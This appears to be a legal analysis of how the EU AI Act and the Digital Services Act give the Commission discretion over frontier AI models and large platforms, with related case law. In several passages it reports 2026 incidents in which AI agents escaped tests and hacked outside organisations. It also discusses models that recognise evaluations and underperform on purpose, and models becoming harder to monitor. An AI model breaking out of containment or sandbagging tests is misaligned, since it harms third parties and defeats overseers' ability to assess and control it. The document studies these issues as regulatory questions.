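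Two competent testers could easily disagree about that, so the law also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). For example, a hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach the threshold in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

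This rule leaves officials less choice than any other in this part of the Act. Anyone with the training records would get the same answer, which is close to the objective criteria the Court asked for in *Meroni*. But only the company has the records. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that its model will meet it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November 2026 open letter in which several campaign groups complained that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power on its own.

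A company above the threshold can argue that its model's specific characteristics mean it "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. For example, the company might have spent most of its computing power on a training method that worked badly, leaving the model well behind the leading ones. The company bears the burden of proof, and if its arguments are "not sufficiently substantiated", the Commission must reject them and the model stays in the class. The Commission has some discretion over how much proof is enough, but it starts with a presumption in its favour.

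The Commission has much more discretion below the threshold, where it may designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. It must take into account the criteria in Springlex's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models*, which include the number of parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), the size of the training data, the computing power, the results of capability tests and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it.

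Apart from that presumption, the annex sets no minimum values or weights for its criteria. The Commission could therefore designate a small model that is unusually good at hacking but has few users, a mediocre model that half the businesses in Europe rely on, or both. It would have to give reasons and stay within the criteria, but the criteria don't determine which model matters more. The word "may" also allows the Commission to decline to designate a model that meets them.

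The Commission can change the rules that bind it. It can move the computing threshold by delegated act, according to its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, and it can update the criteria in Annex XIII the same way. Raising the threshold tenfold would end the presumption for every model between the old figure and the new one. Under the Act, changes to the threshold must reflect the state of the art in technology, and Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act. Both requirements limit the Commission's discretion, though "the state of the art" is a much looser standard than a number.

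A company whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment only after six months, and must give new, objective and detailed reasons. Some companies replace their best model about that often, so a model could still be designated after its company has replaced it.

### What the scientific panel can set in motion

On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise on systemic risks and on how to classify and test models (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They serve for two years in a personal capacity, and most work at universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and no country may have more than three nationals on it.

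The panel's main power is the "qualified alert". Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, it may send one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the systemic-risk class. Suspicion is a low standard, but Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) also requires a simple majority of the members, 31 of 60, so a few worried specialists cannot raise an alert alone.

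An alert must give the facts and the reasons behind it. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, after informing the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. It may also do nothing, and Article 90 does not require it to explain why. For medicines, by contrast, the Commission must give detailed reasons when its decision differs from the agency's opinion.

The panel is independent of AI companies but closer to the Commission than its name suggests. One member, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, is also the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Two other members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. Their past jobs matter little while the panel only advises, but would matter more if the Commission appointed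 either of them to test a model from OpenAI or a competitor, because of the strict impartiality rule that the Court of Justice applied to medicines experts in 2024.

### Questions first, then access to the model

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act requires a company to keep and any other information "necessary" to assess the company's compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send a request on its behalf, but only where the information is necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks.

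In competition cases, the EU courts have let the Commission decide what information is "necessary", but they require it to say what it is looking for. In *HeidelbergCement*, a 2016 case about a suspected cement cartel, the Court of Justice annulled a long questionnaire because the Commission's reasons were too vague for the company or a judge to tell whether the questions were necessary. An AI company could make the same argument against a request that gave "safety" as its only reason.

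The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model on either of two grounds. The first is to check compliance when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, so the Office has to request information before it tests. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the panel. The words "in particular" mean that the Office does not need an alert, and the article does not require a set level of danger. The Office has to consult the AI Board on either ground, but the Board cannot veto the evaluation.

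The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. It can demand access through an API, the interface that lets other software use a model, or by other means, and it can ask for source code. It must give reasons for demanding access, whereas Article 91 requires only a legal basis and a purpose. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

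Before August 2026, the Commission needed companies to agree voluntarily to this kind of access. According to Stan, it tried for months to get access to the Mythos model before Anthropic agreed in June. The Commission can now set a deadline and threaten a fine.

### Who decides inside the Commission

activeMind.legal's *Article 88* gives the text that makes the Commission the only enforcer of these rules. National authorities can ask it to act but cannot act themselves. The Commission must entrust the work to the AI Office, "without prejudice to the powers of organisation of the Commission". Because the AI Office is legally the Commission, the Meroni test does not apply directly. The legislature still has to define the Commission's powers clearly, as the Court held in the food supplements case of 2005, but it does not have to keep discretion out of the Commission's hands.

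A different rule limits what the AI Office's officials may decide. Parliament holds the commissioners collectively responsible, so if one commissioner or a civil servant could settle important matters alone, the others would answer for decisions they had no chance to influence. The Court of Justice worked out the limits in two competition cases.

In *AKZO Chemie v Commission* (1986), the Commission suspected a Dutch chemicals group of using low prices to drive a small British competitor out of business. The commissioner for competition ordered an inspection of the group's offices on behalf of the whole College of Commissioners, and AKZO objected that the College should have decided. The Court held that the College may authorise one of its members to take clearly defined kinds of management or administrative measures, as long as the College itself takes decisions of principle. It treated the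 inspection order as a management measure because an inspection only prepares for a later decision.

In *Commission v BASF* (1994), the Commission had ended such an investigation by fining a group of companies for fixing the price of PVC, a plastic. The College approved the decision in English, French and German and left the competition commissioner to adopt the versions in the other languages. The text the companies received also differed from the one the College had approved. The Court held that the College itself must adopt any decision that finds an infringement and imposes a fine, including its reasons, and that officials may afterwards correct only spelling and grammar. It annulled the decision because the Commission had not authenticated the text in the way its own rules required.

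The Commission's Rules of Procedure likewise let the College empower commissioners, and delegate to directors-general, to take management and administrative measures, provided that it respects collective responsibility. The AI Act does not specify who signs what, so that depends on the College's internal decisions. The two judgments suggest the following division.

| Decision | Why | Most likely decision-maker |
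|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Preparatory, like the inspection of AKZO | A commissioner or a director-general |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Also preparatory, though access to source code is more intrusive | A commissioner or a director-general |
| Designate a model, or reject a company's rebuttal | Imposes new duties on one company but does not find that it broke the law | Uncertain |
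| Change the threshold or the criteria | A general rule for all companies | The College |
| Find an infringement, impose a fine or order a withdrawal | Comparable to the decision in *BASF* | The College |

Designation is the hardest power to classify. Rejecting a weak rebuttal when a model is above the threshold could be seen as administration. The first designation of a small model for its hacking ability looks more like a decision of principle, because every later case will refer to it.

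The line between management and principle resembles the line in *Meroni* between executive powers and policy, but crossing it has milder consequences. A delegated measure is still the Commission's own act, and the College can take the matter back at any time. The College can also act fast without delegating, by adopting a text in writing, without a meeting, if no commissioner objects by a deadline. The BASF rule on reasons may cause more trouble in practice. The AI Office will supply the technical case against a model, perhaps with late test results, and if officials improve the explanation after the College has approved it, a court could annul the whole decision.

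### The requests of August 2026

Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents two days before its powers began. The AI Office prefers "technical compliance dialogues", and the Commission wrote that these would continue in August, with formal powers reserved for cases where talking was not enough.

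The first formal requests went out three weeks later, on 24 August. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". Competition law uses the same term for a request that a company may decline to answer, though it risks a fine for a misleading answer. To compel an answer, the Commission adopts a formal decision, which the company can challenge in court. Article 91 of the AI Act mentions only one kind of request, but the Commission seems to be working in similar steps. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a second one, after which the company faces a fine.

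News reports differ on how many companies had to answer questions about safety. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gave the same figure and quoted a spokesman who said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. Euractiv, which had interviewed the commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they follow the copyright rules, but that only a smaller group of developers of the "most advanced" models received questions about safety. Euractiv's account is more plausible because few companies make such models. Virkkunen also said that some of these companies received no request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months.

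The safety questions covered how companies protect their models from theft by people or AI, how much access they give outside testers, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that Virkkunen described the requests to the scientific panel on 9 October, at its special meeting on loss of control over AI models.

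In May, Christoph asked whether the AI Office would begin with routine questions to everyone or wait for something to go wrong. It did some of both. The August requests were fairly routine, although the summer's incidents had made them more urgent. In October the Commission turned to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Euronews report that Constantin summarises, both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Uuk relays from a Commission spokesperson that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

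### Whether the Act reaches a model still in testing

In the summer's incidents, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's models got into three organisations. Both companies were running tests at the time, which matters because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model until it goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model makes a similar exception. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, who calls the Act "product legislation" that depends on concepts such as placing a product on the market. Under that approach, a model that no customer can use is not yet a product.

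The Commission takes a wider view. It told Soares that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks applies from the start of large-scale training until the company retires the model. It also acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. By calling the report required, the Commission implied that the Act already covered the test.

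The wording of the Act gives the Commission some support. Article 55 requires companies to address systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of their models as well as from their sale and use. Article 52 requires a company to notify the Commission as soon as it learns that its model will pass the threshold, which can happen before training ends and long before release. The preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. But a preamble cannot override an article, and the duties in Articles 52 and 55 apply to general-purpose AI models, a term that excludes models still in research. The company can also reply that these duties make sense for a model it later releases, but do not put every test under the AI Office's authority.

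Article 2(8)'s exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of an AI system outside the laboratory to gather data on how it performs at its intended task. Although Hugging Face was a real target, a company that believed its model was confined to a simulation was not running that kind of trial. The result seems odd, but on the most natural reading a careful field trial falls under the Act and a botched laboratory test does not.

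Whether the exemption applies therefore depends largely on which model escaped. The exemption is hard to invoke if the model was already on sale or was an updated version of one that was. The Commission's guidelines treat later development by the same company as part of the same model's lifecycle. If it was a new model that nobody outside the company could use, the company has the stronger argument.

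The dispute affects the Commission's requests for information less than it might affect its orders. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell advanced models, and the Commission may request information to check whether they meet their duties for those models. How a company contains its models in testing is good evidence of how well it manages risk in general. An order to withdraw a model that was never on the market would be much harder to defend. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a company can also announce that it has shut down the model and now uses another. He wants regulators to check whether companies keep their commitments under the code of practice, a voluntary set of rules for complying with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, which commits them to report cyber incidents and to reassess risks after serious ones.

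The Commission appears to be preparing a case about the companies' conduct more than about any one model. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, and that formal proceedings might open in December or slip to January. Such a case could succeed even if the escaped model was not on the market, but only if Article 55 covers research. If the Commission fines a company on that basis, the company can ask the EU courts to decide that question.

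## Whether judging systemic risk is a technical or a political choice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their frontier models, and the Commission judges whether they have done enough. Its judgement will depend heavily on what counts as a systemic risk. The legislature can leave that judgement to officials if it is technical, but if it is political, Parliament and the Council may have given away a choice that the Treaties oblige them to make themselves.

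### The definition, phrase by phrase

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk partly by things that testers can measure or count and partly in terms that call for a value judgement.

| Phrase | What testers can establish | What needs a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "a risk" | Rough estimates of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be | How to compare a rare catastrophe with a frequent small harm |
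| "specific to the high-impact capabilities" | Whether weaker models can do the same thing | How much extra help makes the danger a new one |
| "significant impact on the Union market due to their reach" | Numbers of users and customers | What counts as significant |
| "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" | Harm that has happened, and forecasts of more | How speculative a forecast may be |
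| "public health, safety, public security" | Deaths, injuries, power cuts, costs | How much harm to accept in return for the benefits |
| "fundamental rights" | Whether a practice restricts a right that courts have defined | Whether the restriction is justified |
| "the society as a whole" | Very little | What a healthy society looks like |
| "can be propagated at scale across the value chain" | How many products build on the model | Not much |

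Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but the Act gives no formula for combining them. Suppose one model creates a one in ten thousand chance each year of an epidemic that kills a million people, and another contributes to 100 deaths a year through bad medical advice. The obvious method, multiplying probability by severity, gives 100 expected deaths a year for both. Few governments would treat the two risks alike, and testing the models cannot settle whether they should.

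The phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" is easier to test. If a two-year-old model writes fraudulent emails as well as the newest one does, the danger does not come from the frontier. This test excludes more of the politically contested risks than critics tend to allow, since many weak models can write a false news story. Lawmakers apparently meant to include disinformation, though. In the preamble, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110* lists false content and harm to democratic processes among its examples, alongside hacking, models that copy themselves and help with weapons, and says the list is not complete.

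The definition's threshold rises as the most advanced models improve. A model that can help somebody make a pathogen in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2029, when it may be far behind the frontier. Read literally, the definition would then exclude a danger that had not diminished. The value-chain phrase also fits some dangers badly. An agent that breaks out of a test and hacks an outside company does its damage without passing through any customer's product.

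Risk to "society as a whole" is the most political category to judge. Someone who cares most about social cohesion and someone who cares most about free argument will see different harms in the same chatbot, and engineering expertise cannot settle which of them is right.

### What the legislature must decide itself

The leading case on choices reserved to the legislature is the sea-border case, *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10, 2012). The EU's border code allowed the Commission to adopt "additional measures" on surveillance, as long as they only supplemented the code's non-essential elements. The Commission's draft failed to win the necessary majority in a committee of member states, so the Council adopted the rules itself in April 2010. Parliament did not object beforehand, though it had the chance. It then sued, and the Court held that its earlier silence did not prevent it from doing so.

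The Council argued that the legislature could decide for itself which elements of a law were essential. The Court answered that the decision must rest on "objective factors amenable to judicial review" (judgment reproduced on BAILII). It found that the border code set out the guards' aims, such as apprehending people who cross illegally, but had no rules on what guards could do to a ship or its passengers. Those powers could vary greatly with political choices, since the law might require guards to use force, allow it only with permission, or forbid it. Powers over foreign ships could also interfere with the sovereign rights of other countries.

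Deciding such questions meant weighing conflicting interests, so the choice belonged to the legislature. The serious interference with the rights of people on board was a separate reason to leave it to the legislature. The Court annulled the whole decision, including its search and rescue guidelines. The Council had labelled these "non-binding", but every joint operation had to follow a plan that incorporated them. The Court kept the rules in force until the legislature replaced them, so that patrols could continue.

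The Council of the European Union's lawyers saw that the judgment mattered beyond border control. In an internal note, *Judgment of the Court of Justice of 5 September 2012* (2012), they observed that the Court had previously let the legislature define the main policy objectives and leave the rest to the Commission. Now the legislature would also have to examine whether a measure involved conflicting interests that called for a political choice, and record that examination so that judges could check it. The lawyers warned that this could limit future delegations, and noted that the Court had not addressed the Council's argument that the rules merely repeated international maritime law.

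### Palumbo's case against systemic risk

Palumbo applies this case law and *Meroni* to the AI Act and to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires the largest platforms to assess systemic risks too.

The argument starts from the values the two laws protect. Courts and legislation have given fundamental rights a fairly settled meaning. They have not done so for "civic discourse" and "society as a whole", and politicians have mostly decided what ideas of that kind mean. Palumbo's example is disinformation. A government could restrict false posts, label them, teach people to recognise them or do nothing, and none of these is correct in the way a load calculation for a bridge is correct. Anyone assessing a risk to civic discourse must first decide what good civic discourse is. In a shorter version of the argument in *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, Palumbo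 (2025) adds that risk managers may even bring in values the laws do not mention, such as sustainability.

It follows that a court has no objective criteria for reviewing the result, although *Meroni* requires them. Palumbo also relies on later cases in which the EU courts treated a choice as political when it was closely tied to a law's main objective. The main objective here is to protect society from these risks, and the laws let whoever manages the risk decide most of what that means.

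Finally, when a platform hides a lawful post because it considers the post part of a systemic risk, it restricts someone's freedom of expression even though no statute forbids the post. The 2012 judgment reserves serious restrictions of rights to the legislature. Palumbo concludes that companies, and the Commission as their supervisor, exercise political discretion that the Treaties do not allow them. No Treaty article expressly prohibits leaving such choices to companies, but Palumbo infers the prohibition from the rule that political choices belong to the legislature.

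One objection is that the legislature itself imposed these duties and required platforms' measures to be reasonable and proportionate. Palumbo replies, persuasively in the case of platforms, that the meaning of those words depends on how serious the risk is thought to be, so demoting a post, labelling it or leaving it alone could each count as proportionate.

Palumbo concedes that the point about rights is weaker for AI models, because models are not places where users meet and argue, and their makers do not police users as platforms do. Some models work like search engines and can hide or reveal information, and others help to make decisions about people. These uses could affect rights, but Palumbo documents no case in which a company restricted rights to reduce a systemic risk from an AI model. Palumbo also acknowledges that the EU courts have never ruled on political discretion in this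 kind of regulation.

Biology is a better example than search engines. A filter that blocks a terrorist's questions about viruses may also block a virologist's. If the company opens the model only to approved users, it decides who counts as a proper scientist. But these restrictions probably do not interfere with rights as gravely as the border rules did, since a virologist can still use a library, while a passenger on a seized ship cannot leave.

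### Uncertainty written into the law

Other critics object to the language of risk. As Palumbo reports, Griffin argues in work on the platform law that this language hides political conflicts and favours people with a certain kind of technical knowledge. On this view, a citizen who thinks chatbots are making public life worse has to argue in terms of scenarios and risk scores or be ignored. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario find no agreement on how to assess systemic risks, so choosing a method also means choosing values.

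Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues more broadly that the AI Act makes uncertainty about AI a permanent part of the law. In finance, systemic risk means that one failure can set off others in a connected system, as in the 2008 crisis. The AI Act uses the term for damage to almost any part of society, and most of that damage has not happened. Its tests compare new models with existing ones, so the Commission can update the tests only after the technology has moved on. Each update postpones the decision about which dangers the law is meant to prevent. Drawing on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, Carey calls such thresholds "empty", because they give a company extra duties but no information about the risk.

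That criticism is fair when applied to the computing threshold, which only sorts models and was never meant to describe a danger, but it is less fair to the Act as a whole. In 2024 the legislature named offensive hacking and loss of human control in the preamble, two years before agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations. Having to follow the evidence is not in itself a defect in the law, since medicines regulators also change their view when new side effects appear. Carey does not argue that the models should go unregulated.

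Carey criticises the Act more sharply, arguing that it leaves companies to define the risks and that they will prefer risks they can quantify. As evidence, Carey cites a draft of the code of practice that required companies to assess a list of selected risks but placed risks to fundamental rights among those for "potential consideration".

### What the Code of Practice settles

Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the final Code's safety chapter over nine months, with comments from companies and campaign groups. *Code of Practice* (2025), by Zacherl, one of the chapter's vice-chairs, gives the full text. A company may comply with the Act in some other way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and signing the Code does not prove compliance.

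The Code makes the definition much more concrete by requiring every signatory to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, offensive hacking, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, starting from the broad headings in the Act. Risks to rights and society therefore remain in the final version, but a company has much more room to conclude that its model poses none.

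The chairs and vice-chairs wanted the Commission to go further and state that the heaviest duties cover only risks specific to the frontier. They had drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have those duties.

How much risk is acceptable is a different matter, and here the Code leaves the initial decision to the company:

1. The company estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It may use numbers or words such as "moderate" and "critical".
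2. It divides each specified risk into tiers that it can measure by what the model is able to do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's present abilities.
3. It explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why that is a sound method.
4. It adds a safety margin, for instance because testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do.
5. It goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the risk again, and if necessary restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
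6. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report with a detailed justification, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

Suppose a model gets into a replica hospital network once in two hundred attempts. One company might set its limit at one success in ten and another at one in a thousand. The model would pass the first limit and fail the second, although both companies can measure and defend their limits. The Code requires tiers to be "appropriate", which it defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. This requirement excludes carelessly set limits, but it doesn't settle which of two carefully set limits a company should use.

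Another provision, in the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), often calls for companies to use at least the state of the art unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. This should make the companies' test methods more alike, but it will not do the same for their risk limits, because a limit depends on how much danger the company thinks other people should bear.

The Code narrows the choice of which dangers to address and leaves the choice of limits to AI companies, at least initially. It is less clear whether this is delegation in the sense of *Meroni*. The scrap-metal bodies of the 1950s set costs for their competitors, and the High Authority claimed that it could not correct their figures. An AI company, by contrast, sets limits for its own model, much as a ladder manufacturer decides how strong its ladders must be, and the Commission can reject those limits.

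But unlike the ladder maker's customers, who choose to climb the ladder, the patients in a hacked hospital may never have heard of the model. And if the Commission tells a company that one success in ten is too many, it needs some idea of what rate would be acceptable. When the Commission and the company disagree, the Commission makes the political part of the decision. The Code therefore does not resolve Palumbo's objection, but under it the Commission will have a written justification to consider, which gives a judge more to review than the Act alone would.

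Carey objects that the companies that create the risks also helped shape the rules. Independent chairs are a partial answer, though experts have no more of a mandate from voters than companies do. As long as the Code is voluntary, the 2012 judgment probably does not affect it. The Council's lawyers read the passage on guidelines to mean that a measure's substance matters more than its label, so measures that do not in fact bind anyone cannot be essential elements. This could change if the Commission used its power under the AI Act to give a code general validity through an implementing act. A level of acceptable risk in that code would then look like a Commission rule for the whole industry.

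### Two replies from the law

Defenders of the Act can say that broad terms are normal in EU law. In 2022, ruling on Poland's challenge to platforms' copyright duties (C-401/19), the Court of Justice accepted that open wording may be necessary to keep up with changing circumstances. According to Palumbo, the Court also accepted that open wording can leave companies free to choose the measures that work best. This is a good defence of words like "appropriate". It is a weaker defence of "society as a whole", because it was clear in the copyright case which interest the platforms had to protect, while the AI Act leaves that partly open.

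They can also say that the legislature chose the aim and the Commission only pursues it. This did not save the border rules, because the border code also had an aim but did not list what guards could do to people. The AI Act does list what officials can do, from requesting information to recalling a model. The 2012 judgment helps the Commission on this point, because Parliament and the Council themselves decided that officials may take a model off the market.

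The AI Act leaves open how great a danger must be to count as systemic risk. In 2014 the Court let ESMA answer a similar question, whether an emergency had arrived, and the Commission has a stronger position under the Treaties than any agency. However, ESMA's power came with a list of factors to weigh and a three-month limit, and the definition of systemic risk has neither.

### Weapons, hacking and loss of control

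Palumbo's argument depends heavily on values like civic discourse, but the dangers that worry most people about frontier models are different. Political parties do not disagree about whether nerve gas should be easier to get. A judge can accept that an epidemic harms public health, or that a power cut in a hospital endangers patients, without taking a political position. For chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, the claim that the values themselves are contested largely fails. Harmful manipulation is the exception among the Code's four risks, because the line between manipulation and persuasion is itself politically disputed.

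A court could check the assessment of some risks more easily than others. Hacking is the easiest to measure, because testers can see whether a model gets into the test network. It also involves the clearest conflict of interests. Withdrawing the model would protect some hospitals from attackers but leave others with security flaws they would have found by using it. An official who orders the withdrawal is weighing one group's safety against another's, which is close to what the Court in 2012 called a political choice.

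With biological weapons, researchers can measure how much further novices get in the laboratory with the model than without it, but not how many people would then try to start an epidemic. The final estimate combines a decent experiment with a guess about rare and malicious people, and the guess may matter more. A judge could still check whether the reasoning is coherent, as the EU courts do for medicines.

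Loss of control is the reverse of hacking, in that the goal is hardly controversial but the evidence is hard to read. Nobody wants a model that escapes its makers. But the Code's definition of deception includes a model that notices it is being evaluated and deliberately performs worse. If a model can do that, a reassuring test result may mean that it is safe or that it recognised the test. The incidents of 2026 help because investigators can study what the agents did outside the test. Experts will still disagree, but mostly about facts, so the discretion is technical even where it is very wide.

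One part of the critique holds for all these dangers, because somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The *Pfizer* judgment on animal feed leaves that decision to politically responsible institutions such as the Commission, so the Commission may decide in a single case. A legal problem is more likely if, for consistency, it writes the acceptable level into a general rule. A figure for the tolerable chance of a mass-casualty attack would be hard to describe as a non-essential element of the AI Act, and under the 2012 judgment only Parliament and the Council can adopt essential elements.

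The Commission can satisfy the essential-elements rule more easily if it decides case by case without a published limit, but a published limit would serve companies and judges better. In the 2024 Banco Popular case, which concerned agencies, the Court refused to treat individual decisions more leniently than general rules. It has not said whether the same applies to the Commission when the legislature has left a political choice open.

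## Court rulings on the Commission's discretion over large online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives the Commission powers over large online platforms that closely resemble its powers over frontier models, and companies have already challenged some of the resulting decisions in court. Like the rules on frontier models, the DSA uses the term "systemic risk". It reserves its heaviest duties for the largest services, and only the Commission can enforce them. Palumbo notes that the EU had previously given the Commission this kind of direct supervision only in fields such as competition law, where the harm is easier to quantify.

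The heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Their providers must analyse the systemic risks of their services and may have to redesign those services. They must also pay for an independent audit, open some of their data to researchers and publish an archive of the advertisements they show. They pay the Commission an annual fee for supervising them.

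| | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What puts a service or model in the strictest class | 45 million monthly users | High-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above 10^25 training operations |
| Can a company above the threshold argue that it poses no systemic risk? | No | Yes, exceptionally |
| Can the Commission add a service or model below the threshold? | No | Yes, using the criteria in Annex XIII |
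| Compulsory yearly audit by an outside firm | Yes | No |

### Presuming risk from size

Zalando, a German online shop for clothes and beauty products, lost the first of several challenges to the Commission's designations (A&L Goodbody, *Zalando v Commission*, 2025). It sells its own stock and also hosts other sellers, but only the hosting makes it an online platform under the DSA. The site had more than 83 million users. Zalando estimated from sales figures that only about 30 million of them used the part with outside sellers, which would have kept it below the threshold.

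The General Court ruled for the Commission on 3 September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025), Zalando could not show which visitors had seen outside sellers' information. For some products, a shopper learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. The Commission could therefore treat all 83 million visitors as having seen the information. The General Court also rejected Zalando's arguments that the rules breached legal certainty, equal treatment and proportionality.

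Zalando appealed on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) summarises the appeal's six grounds, which include claims that the judges wrongly presumed what users had seen and reversed the burden of proof. If the ruling stands, it could help the Commission against an AI developer whose records do not show how much computing power it used for each model.

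Amazon made a broader argument, accepting that its store had more than 45 million users but challenging the threshold itself. The Commission replied that Amazon was really objecting to the duties that follow from designation, which were not the legal basis of the decision. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), decided on 19 November, the General Court agreed to consider the argument because the Commission had applied the threshold in designating the store. Article 277 TFEU permits this kind of challenge, and an AI company could probably use it against the computing threshold.

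Amazon argued that the threshold infringed its freedom to run a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. The General Court agreed that the duties interfere with this freedom, since they can be expensive and force a company to reorganise its work. But it held that the legislature has broad discretion where a law involves political, economic and social choices. A court can strike down such a choice only if it is "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim, not merely because a milder alternative exists.

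Amazon argued that online marketplaces cannot cause systemic risk because they do not form a system. Banks lend to one another, so one failure can spread, but a bad product on Amazon does not bring down another shop. The General Court answered that the DSA concerns risks to society that could affect a significant part of the EU's population. Irene Kamara, a law professor at Tilburg, told Courthouse News that the test is therefore who may be harmed. A similar argument would probably fail for AI models, although the AI Act has its own definition of systemic risk, which requires that a risk can spread "at scale across the value chain".

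Amazon also claimed that illegal goods are more likely to turn up on small marketplaces, because large ones protect their reputations. This might be true without undermining the threshold. If 1% of the users of a site with a million users come across a dangerous product, but only 0.1% of the users of a site with 50 million do, the larger site is ten times safer for each user but exposes 50,000 people, compared with 10,000 on the smaller one. The General Court noted that a large user base increases the number of people who can obtain such products, and that Amazon had no evidence for its claim that the products would not spread faster on large marketplaces. The Court also used Amazon's own advertising rules as evidence against it, because a ban on political and deceptive advertisements implies that sellers might try to place them.

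Finally, Amazon proposed that the Commission assess each platform's actual effects, or at least let companies rebut a presumption. The Commission had considered qualitative criteria when drafting the law but rejected them because judging each case separately would be slower, more expensive and provide less legal certainty. The General Court accepted those reasons.

The ruling supports the computing threshold in the AI Act, which the legislature also chose itself and which companies can rebut. But computing power is a less direct measure of danger than user numbers. More users means more people exposed, whereas more computing power suggests a more capable model, which may or may not be more dangerous. The ruling gives less support to the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold, because that power depends on the kind of open criteria that the Commission itself had described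 as a source of legal uncertainty in the DSA. The ruling does not make those criteria unlawful, since the General Court decided only that the legislature was free to prefer a number.

The ruling also did not decide whether the legislature had delegated too much to the Commission. Amazon relied on Charter rights, and the Commission must designate any platform that has 45 million users, so there was little discretion to challenge. A trade association supporting Amazon complained that the duties to assess and reduce risks were vague. The General Court replied that the association had not shown that this vagueness stopped the duties from protecting consumers. That does not answer Palumbo's objection that vague duties leave political choices to the wrong people. Scholars still disagree about what the judgment settled. *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act* (Stanescu, 2026) replies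 to critics who had used the judgment against an earlier paper on systemic risk. Amazon told AFP that it intended to appeal (*EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules*, 2025).

### The method for counting users

The Commission lost two cases over the supervisory fee, one brought by Meta for Facebook and Instagram and the other by TikTok. The DSA requires each platform's fee to be proportionate to its number of users. It also requires the Commission to set out the "detailed methodology" for the fee in a delegated act.

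The Commission adopted that delegated act in March 2023. The act included a formula for calculating fees from user numbers, but for counting users it only listed possible sources: figures the platforms had reported, figures the authorities had requested, or "any other information available". Because the platforms counted in different ways and some kept their methods confidential, the Commission bought estimates from two data companies, SensorTower and Similarweb. It then wrote a common counting method and attached it to the fee decision each company received in November 2023.

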